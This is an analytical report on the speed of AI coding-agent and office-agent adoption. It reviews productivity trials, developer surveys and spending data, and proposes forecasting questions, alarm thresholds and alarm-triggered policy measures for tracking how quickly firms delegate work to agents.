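Programmers adopted agents before there was good evidence that the tools saved time. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. Adoption on GitHub accelerated twice during those months.

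The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits (METR, 2026). Both estimates are statistically compatible with no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates the speedup at 6% overall, and between 5% and 25% depending on context.

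METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, because between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people from taking part. But the reluctance to work without AI was itself a sign of adoption, since by late 2025 some developers would rather lose paid work than give up their agents.

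Developers report much larger gains than the trials found. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they produced with AI. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much, up from about 1.3 times a year earlier, according to a summary by clawdbytes (2026). The earlier figure is hard to trust because developers badly misjudged their own speed in the first trial.

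At Anthropic, code merged per person began to climb in 2025, but output in OpenAI's Codex project did not rise until early 2026. Among the Codex project's core contributors, the share of working days with at least 12 hours' worth of output was about 7% in the second half of 2025, 18% in the first quarter of 2026 and 25% in the second quarter. Epoch AI treats such estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler. METR (2026) points out a related flaw in estimates based on records of agent sessions, which leave out the tasks people do without AI.

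Kwa has tried to convert Anthropic's eightfold increase in code into an increase in useful work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up nothing else. In a standard economic model, if they produce M times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of

M^0.5,

which is about 2.8 when M is 8. If AI-written code needs twice as many lines to do the same job, M is really 4 and total output only doubles. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The share of code written by AI is even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that nobody knows how to convert it into a speedup, although it may have some value as a predictor.

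An ordinary software firm would gain less. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. The rest is design, testing, discussion and review. If coding takes 30% of the firm's time and agents make it eight times faster, the firm saves 26% of its total time.

Code review is likely to take more time as agents write more code. In Robbes and colleagues' data, the median agent-assisted commit adds 31 lines, compared with 11 for a commit by a person alone. Some projects respond by reviewing less. Amplifying examined 268 merged pull requests by agents in more established public projects last summer, and only 44% had a human reviewer other than the author. Anthropic, where checking already limits how much agents produce, has Claude review every proposed change. But when the company ran that review on old code, Claude caught only about a third of the bugs behind past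 incidents on its website.

### How much warning the signals gave

The start of 2026 is the natural date to test against because adoption on GitHub, spending and measured output all rose quickly within a few months of it. The next table shows how long before January each signal moved and whether outsiders could have seen the change.

| Signal | When it moved | Warning before January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
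| Release of a usable agent | February 2025 | 11 months |
| Models complete hour-long software tasks | March 2025 | About 10 months |
| Traces of agents on GitHub | From the end of February 2025 | Up to 10 months for anyone searching GitHub; none for readers of the studies, which appeared in 2026 |
| Claude Code's revenue reaches $1 billion a year | November 2025 | 2 months at most |
| Code merged per person at Anthropic | During 2025 | None, because Anthropic published the figures in June 2026 |
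| Output of Codex contributors | First quarter of 2026 | None |

The release of a usable agent and the hour-long time horizon gave the longest warning, but neither showed when the surge would come. Traces on GitHub measured adoption more directly, but they could be misleading. An early version of Robbes and colleagues' study reported hints of a slowdown in autumn 2025, a few months before the sharpest rise. Knowing the capability data well did not guarantee a good forecast either. In February 2026, a METR researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that their predictions about AI software engineering, made on 14 January, already looked much too conservative.

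A warning of 10 or 11 months would be plenty for a regulator with existing powers. It would be slightly too short for a response that takes 12 months, as California's SB 53 did, and far too short for a law like the EU's AI Act.

Adoption may be harder to detect early in other occupations. The earliest signal of actual use in coding comes from searching GitHub for traces of agents, and nobody can search the world's accounting records that way. Accounting will have no equivalent signal unless software suppliers publish the share of changes to records that agents make.

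Coding is also a single case, and a very favourable one. Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, so if office work followed coding's timetable, its surge would begin around December. The October spending data show no broad move outside engineering, but coding-agent adoption on GitHub also seemed to be slowing at the same stage, in autumn 2025. Accounting and law score lower on the features above, which suggests they will take longer. However, office agents started with much better models than Claude Code did, and many firms had already approved an AI supplier for their programmers.

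## How forecasters could track and test the indicators

The signals that gave the longest warning in coding are easy to identify after the surge. To learn whether similar signals give early warning elsewhere, forecasters have to write down in advance what they expect and which results would count against those expectations. Several groups already do this for AI in general, but few of their questions concern adoption, and none of the questions below separates agents from chatbots.

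### What forecasters already predict

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects forecasts of AI use. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports predictions from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. One question is what share of American work hours generative AI will assist, as measured by a survey of workers. The median expert expected 18% in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. The experts' medians were 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a play-money market on the same question.

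The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the actual share at 4.1% in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If growth was steady in between, the share was a little over 5% at the end of 2025, so the experts' forecasts were too low. But LEAP had shown them a baseline of 2% for 2024, which the survey's economists later revised to about 4.1%. An expert who answered 4% for 2025 expected use to double, but on the revised figures that answer means no growth. If the share keeps growing at its recent percentage rate, it will reach about 9% at the end of 2027 and around 20% at the end of 2030, slightly above both medians.

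The closest thing to a resolved adoption forecast is one about AI companies' revenue. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress, answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that they predicted most benchmark results well but underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Here too the baseline was out of date, at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because even threefold growth from the correct baseline would have given $19.2 billion.

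Staff at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, took part in that survey. Thomas Larsen placed 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Eli Lifland kept his entry anonymous because he was deciding how the questions resolved. These are good results, but they don't show that the staff can predict how quickly ordinary firms will use agents, because only the revenue question was closely related to adoption.

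Experts have also underestimated AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that specialists gave probabilities of 21% to 44% to the scores that models later achieved on three benchmarks. Superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave 7% to 20%.

The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts the length of a "diffusion gap" in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). This is the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most, and he thinks AI has spread faster so far. AI might also speed adoption by doing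 its own integration work, while regulation could slow it. Nobody can score this forecast until AI that could do 90% of those jobs exists, so it is little use as an early warning.

Other questions attract few forecasters. A Metaculus question (2025) is about the share of business leaders who will consider their use of AI mature in 2029. In October 2025, the estimate was 75.4%, based on three forecasters. A manager whose company only subscribes to a chatbot could call its use of AI mature, so even an accurate forecast would reveal little about agents.

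| Question | Forecast | When made or published | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted share of US work hours, 2025 | 4% (expert median) | November 2025 | Probably a little over 5% |
| The same, 2027 | 8% (expert median) | November 2025 | 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| The same, 2027 | 38% chance of 5–10%; 48% chance of more (play-money market) | December 2025 | As above |
| The same, 2030 | 18% (expert median) | November 2025 | As above |
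| Combined revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | Start of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Business leaders who call their AI deployment mature, 2029 | 75.4% (three forecasters) | October 2025 | Open |
| Diffusion gap | 50% chance of under ten years | June 2026 | Open |

Prediction market traders expect more AI use in 2030 than the experts do. In May 2026, the probabilities in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* implied a median between 20% and 25%, with a one in five chance that AI would assist more than half of all work hours. Trading was thin, so one enthusiastic trader could have moved those numbers a lot.

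### From a target event to an alarm

A forecaster who wants to test an indicator of a closing lag could proceed as follows.

1. Choose a target event that anyone can check, with a date.
2. Pick indicators that measure different causes, such as integration costs, interfaces and supervision.
3. Record each indicator's baseline and save a copy, because publishers revise their figures.
4. Fix the level that counts as an alarm before the next figures arrive.
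5. Measure the lead time from the day an alarming figure was published to the day the target event happened.
6. Count the alarms that no event followed, and the events that no alarm preceded.

Forecasters can't currently check whether the lag halves within two years, because nobody measures the length of the tasks that firms routinely delegate. Halving the lag would also be demanding. If the lag is 14.4 months and the length of task that frontier agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, delegated task length would have to double about every 2.8 months, growing roughly 400-fold in two years. A more practical target is a level of use that a survey can measure, although this leaves out what happens at the frontier.

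Where no measurement exists, forecasters sometimes predict opinions instead. LEAP's forecasters, for example, predict what share of their own panel will say in 2030 that integration difficulties significantly slowed adoption. Such questions can be resolved, but readers can easily mistake a prediction about what experts will say for a prediction about the world. According to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a reader pointed out an error of this kind. Murphy and colleagues also had to drop a question about AI tutoring in schools because so many respondents misunderstood it. Trying questions on a dozen people first would be an easy way to find such problems.

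Sarma and colleagues recommend using conditional questions to find out how a forecast would change under different policies. A ministry could ask for two forecasts of agent use in 2028, one assuming it passes a liability law and one assuming it doesn't. Only the forecast whose assumption comes true can be checked against the outcome, but the difference between the two is more useful to the ministry than a single number because it shows what effect forecasters expect the law to have.

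### Two model questions

The questions below use series that already exist. One covers breadth of adoption and the other is the best available stand-in for depth.

| | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will at least 40% of American firms be using AI at the end of 2027? | Will generative AI assist at least 12% of American work hours in the second half of 2027? |
| Source | The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey: national share of firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | The Real-Time Population Survey's series on work hours assisted by generative AI, for all employed adults, as shown on FRED |
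| Measure | Average of the last six surveys that end by 31 December 2027 | Average of the third and fourth quarters of 2027 |
| Baseline | 23.3% in the six surveys ending 4 October 2026 | 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Settlement | Figures on the bureau's website on 31 January 2028 | Figures on FRED on 31 March 2028 |
| Revisions | Use the figures shown on the settlement date and ignore later changes | If the baseline quarter has changed, multiply the 12% threshold by the new figure divided by 6.3 |
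| Wording changes | If the bureau tests both wordings in the same period, convert the new figures with the ratio between them. If not, cancel the question when the first two surveys with the new wording average more than 2 points above or below the last two with the old | Cancel the question unless the economists publish a series that links the old and new wording |
| Missing data | Use the surveys available, but cancel the question if there are fewer than three from the final 12 weeks | Use one quarter if the other is missing; cancel the question if both are |

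The share in the breadth question would reach about 37% if it kept rising by 2.5 points every 12 weeks, as in the latest figures, or about 43% if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. A threshold of 40% therefore separates steady growth from accelerating growth. The depth figure would reach about 9% at its recent rate of growth, so reaching 12% would require growth more than one and a half times as fast.

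The wording rule gives sensible results for both recent changes to the Census question. It would have cancelled a forecasting question open in November 2025, when the reported rate jumped from about 10% to 18%, but not one open in October 2026. According to Ramp, one economist at the bureau opposed the earlier change because it broke the trend from 2023 to 2025. The bureau could have preserved that trend by asking both versions for a few months.

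The revision rule deals with LEAP's problem by raising the threshold in proportion to the baseline. When the baseline changed from 2% to 4.1%, a 4% threshold would have risen to 8.2%. Good Judgment Open's question on OpenAI's and Anthropic's adoption rates (2026) uses a simpler rule, taking Ramp's data "as first reported". That prevents arguments about later changes, but it would have worked badly for Ramp's August spending figures, which were too low because transactions were missing.

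Neither question isolates agents, and the depth question could miss growing reliance on AI because people may spend fewer hours using it as they hand over whole tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how many of the people who perform a task use AI for it, regardless of how long they use it. For more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the people who perform the task use AI for it, but the share reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks. If the economists repeat the measurement, forecasters could ask whether AI will be used by at least half of the people who perform the task in more than 10% of job tasks by the end of 2028. That question would come closer to measuring routine use than either of the two above.

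### Lead times and false alarms

Forecasters should date an indicator's warning from when they could have seen the data. For example, most people could not have used the traces of coding agents on GitHub as a warning, because the studies that counted them came out after the surge. Forecasters also need to see an indicator succeed more than once before relying on it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis cautions that only a longer record can confirm whether firms have become better at predicting their own AI use.

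Small samples can set off an alarm by chance. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* reports that the share of hours AI assists in scientific occupations rose from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.1% and then 12.7%, before falling to 10.1%. An alarm set to go off when the share doubles within two quarters would have done so in early 2026, although use across the whole workforce was rising slowly.

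Poleg, who charts the same survey's figures by industry, averages three quarters at a time because single quarters are noisy. This alarm would still have gone off with averaging, because the three-quarter average for scientific occupations more than doubled, from 4.4% at the end of 2025 to 9.6% two quarters later. Scientists may have changed how they work, and another year of data should show whether they have.

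The risk grows with the number of series. If each of 20 industries has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A forecaster who watches all 20 industries and reports only the most dramatic one will therefore raise an alarm in most quarters. One remedy is to require several industries to pass the level at the same time.

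Weak adoption data can just as easily give false reassurance that the lag is not closing. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from Census data that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one point to 11%, and described demand as surprisingly flimsy. But the share of firms using AI rose steadily over the following year. Each indicator therefore needs thresholds, set in advance, both for concluding that the lag is closing and for concluding that it is not.

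Proving that an indicator rarely gives false alarms takes a long time. Suppose it has stayed quiet through every one of n periods in which adoption did not surge. Forecasters can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

To get that limit under 15%, forecasters need 19 quiet periods, or almost five years of quarterly data. They could gather cases faster by treating each industry or country as a separate test. But firms everywhere buy the same few models, so 20 industries provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated cases would.

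### How far a signal should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that the lag will halve within two years, and Ramp then reports that AI spending at the median firm has accelerated sharply. The forecaster thinks such a report would appear 60% of the time if the lag were going to halve in that time, and 15% of the time if it were not. All of these numbers are invented.

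In 100 situations like this one, the lag halves in 15, and the signal appears in 9 of those. It also appears in about 13 of the other 85. The chance that the lag will halve, given the signal, is therefore

9 / (9 + 12.75) = 41%.

Forecasters can also do the calculation with odds. The signal is four times more likely if the lag is about to halve than if it is not (60% against 15%), so it multiplies the odds by four. A second signal of equal strength would multiply them by four again and raise the chance of halving to 74%, if it is independent of the first. A test showing that many software suppliers had started to give agents write access might be such a signal.

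If AI spending at the median firm has already accelerated, a jump in the share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI would add little evidence that the lag is about to halve, since both measures come from the same payments. Suppose that, after such an acceleration, the share jumps 90% of the time if the lag is about to halve and 75% of the time if it is not. Seeing the jump then raises the odds of a halving by a factor of only 1.2.

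| Evidence | Chance that the lag halves |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Spending at the median firm does not accelerate | 8% |
| Spending accelerates | 41% |
| Spending accelerates and more of the same firms pay for AI | 46% |
| Spending accelerates and, independently, suppliers open their software to agents | 74% |

Indicators from separate publishers are not necessarily independent, because a popular new model could raise payments, downloads and reported use in surveys in the same month without any lasting change in how firms work. The updated probability also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, the input forecasters know least about. If the spending signal appeared 30% of the time when the lag was not about to halve, seeing it would raise the chance of a halving to only 26%.

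### A tracking table

The alarm levels in the table at the end of this subsection are proposals, and forecasters should change them once they have data on false alarms.

For *firms using AI*, the proposed alarm threshold is a gain of 4 points between one six-survey average and the next, compared with 2.5 points in the latest figures. Continued gains of 4 points would double the share from its present level in about a year. A government that needs a year to respond would then have to start when adoption is half the level it considers serious.

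*AI-assisted work hours* have grown by roughly 30% a year, so growth of 60% would be about twice the normal pace. The comparison should use averages over three quarters, because even national figures can dip while the trend is upward. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming show that a related measure, the share of hours that AI saves, slipped from 1.81% to 1.75% in the third quarter of 2025 but had reached 2.16% by early 2026.

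*Spending outside engineering* should set off an alarm when, for three months in a row, three other departments each account for at least a tenth of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A few large buyers or a bookkeeping change could lift one department past that level, as may have happened with customer support, but are unlikely to lift three. Waiting three months also leaves time for late transactions to arrive.

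*Sunday's share of tokens* reached 9.8% in late 2025 and then fell, so a 9% threshold would already have produced one false alarm. It would be new for the share to exceed 10% in two successive quarters.

The proposed threshold for *write access by default* is 50 of the 100 most widely used business software products. If a typical task needs three products, and suppliers decide independently whether to grant write access, an agent could complete only 13% of such tasks at 50 products (0.5³) and 51% at 80 (0.8³). An alarm at 50 would therefore come before most of the increase in the work open to agents.

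The *fast deployments* indicator reaches its level when half of first-time buyers reach routine use within 13 weeks. In the hypothetical invoice project from "The cost of connecting agents to existing systems", approvals, new procedures and training alone took 12 weeks. Firms could reach a median of 13 weeks only if the technical work had almost disappeared or approvals had become faster, and either would be an important change.

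| Indicator | Publisher | Frequency | Cause it measures | Proposed alarm | Reading against a closing lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI, six-survey average | Census Bureau | Every two weeks | Breadth of adoption | Up at least 4 points in 12 weeks | Up 1 point or less |
| AI-assisted work hours, three-quarter average | Real-Time Population Survey | Quarterly | Depth of use | At least 60% above a year earlier | 30% or less above a year earlier |
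| Departments outside engineering with at least 10% of AI spending | Ramp | Monthly, if Ramp continues | Spread beyond coding | Three departments for three months | Engineering still above 70% |
| Sunday's share of weekly tokens | Ramp | Quarterly, if Ramp continues | Looser supervision | Above 10% for two quarters | Below 7% |
| Major software products with write access by default | Nobody yet | Quarterly | Agent-ready interfaces | 50 of 100 | No increase in a year |
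| First deployments in routine use within 13 weeks | Nobody yet | Quarterly | Integration cost | Half | No increase in a year |

No single row is strong enough evidence to act on. Forecasters could reasonably announce a general warning when two rows with different causes and different publishers pass their levels within six months, counting the two Ramp rows as one. They should also record the frontier's current doubling time next to the table, because faster adoption won't close the lag if models improve even faster.

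### Missing, biased and inflated figures

When an indicator stops being published, forecasters should consider why before changing their estimates. A government shutdown stopped the Census survey for six weeks in 2025, and because that gap had nothing to do with AI, it was no reason to update. A company, however, may stop publishing for reasons related to adoption. Suppose Ramp were twice as likely to drop a series when adoption stalls as when it surges. If Ramp dropped the series, a forecaster who had put the probability of the lag halving at 15% should lower it to about 8%. Academic series may also stop, and FRED lists no next release date for the data on AI-assisted hours.

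Several of the best sources sell AI or related products, so forecasters can use their figures but should allow for selective publication. Suppose a supplier would find a favourable figure to publish 60% of the time if the lag were closing, and 40% of the time if it were not. Seeing such a figure should then raise a forecaster's estimate that the lag is closing from 15% to only 21%. Figures deserve more weight when the supplier has committed to a definition and a publication date in advance, because it then has to publish bad news too. Audited accounts also deserve more weight than blog posts.

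Firms can inflate some measures without delegating more work. If a manager rewards staff for using AI, token use will probably rise, but an employee can raise it by leaving an agent running on something useless. Counts of finished tasks accepted by a customer or another department are harder to fake. If an alarm triggers regulation, though, firms benefit from keeping the numbers down. They could add an approval step that staff click through without reviewing anything, so that the work no longer counts as unattended. Official alarms should therefore rely mainly on measures that the regulated firms do not control, such as household surveys and direct tests of software.

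Most of these series cover only the United States. One exception is the survey of executives in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, which asked identical questions in four countries and found the lowest rate of use in Australia, at 59% of firms. Repeating the survey regularly would let other governments set their own warning thresholds. Combining existing figures is less promising. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates annual growth of 27% in a European Union series and 52% in a shorter one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and warns against merging them because their definitions differ. Neither series would help a government track adoption in China or India.

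### Measures tied to an alarm

A government can save time by preparing a measure in advance and linking it to an alarm. In American unemployment insurance, for example, extra weeks of benefits begin without a new vote when a state's unemployment rate passes levels set in law. For AI agents, a law could name the indicators and their alarm levels, have an independent statistics office declare an alarm, and end the measure after six months unless the indicators stay above those levels.

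Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policies can respond to effects seen in the labour market, while safety and security measures should follow what AI systems can do. An alarm based on adoption indicators might therefore release money for retraining, but a power company should not wait for that alarm before improving its cyberdefences, because an attacker needs only one capable agent.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the cost of being wrong. If a measure costs K whether or not the lag is closing, and prevents harm worth B if it is, acting is worthwhile when the probability p satisfies

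pB > K, or p > K/B.

The next table applies this to three invented measures and the probabilities from the example above.

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if the lag is closing | Worth starting above | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents involving agents | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% | None beyond the 15% starting estimate |
| Extra staff for employment and benefit offices | $300 million | $1 billion | 30% | One signal (41%) |
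| Temporary human approval for some unattended work | $600 million | $1 billion | 60% | Two independent signals (74%) |

Two signals from the same payments, at 46%, would justify the extra staff but not the approval rule.

Even a sensible policy will often respond to false alarms. In the example, the spending signal appears in about 22 of 100 situations, and 13 of those alarms are false. Hiring the extra staff every time would cost the government about $6.5 billion and prevent $9 billion of harm. Imposing the approval rule every time would prevent the same harm but cost about $13 billion.

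Waiting for stronger evidence also has a drawback. If adoption doubles every six months, a government that waits half a year for a second signal will face twice as much adoption. One compromise is to divide an expensive measure into stages. After a single signal, a regulator could write the approval rule, consult on it and train its inspectors, then impose the rule only if an independent signal followed. A false alarm would take up some staff time, but firms would carry on as before.

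After two or three false alarms, ministers may ignore a true one and firms may stop preparing. A government could reduce this risk by publishing the expected number of false alarms at the start. Officials who have told parliament to expect 13 false alarms out of 22 can defend the system when one happens.
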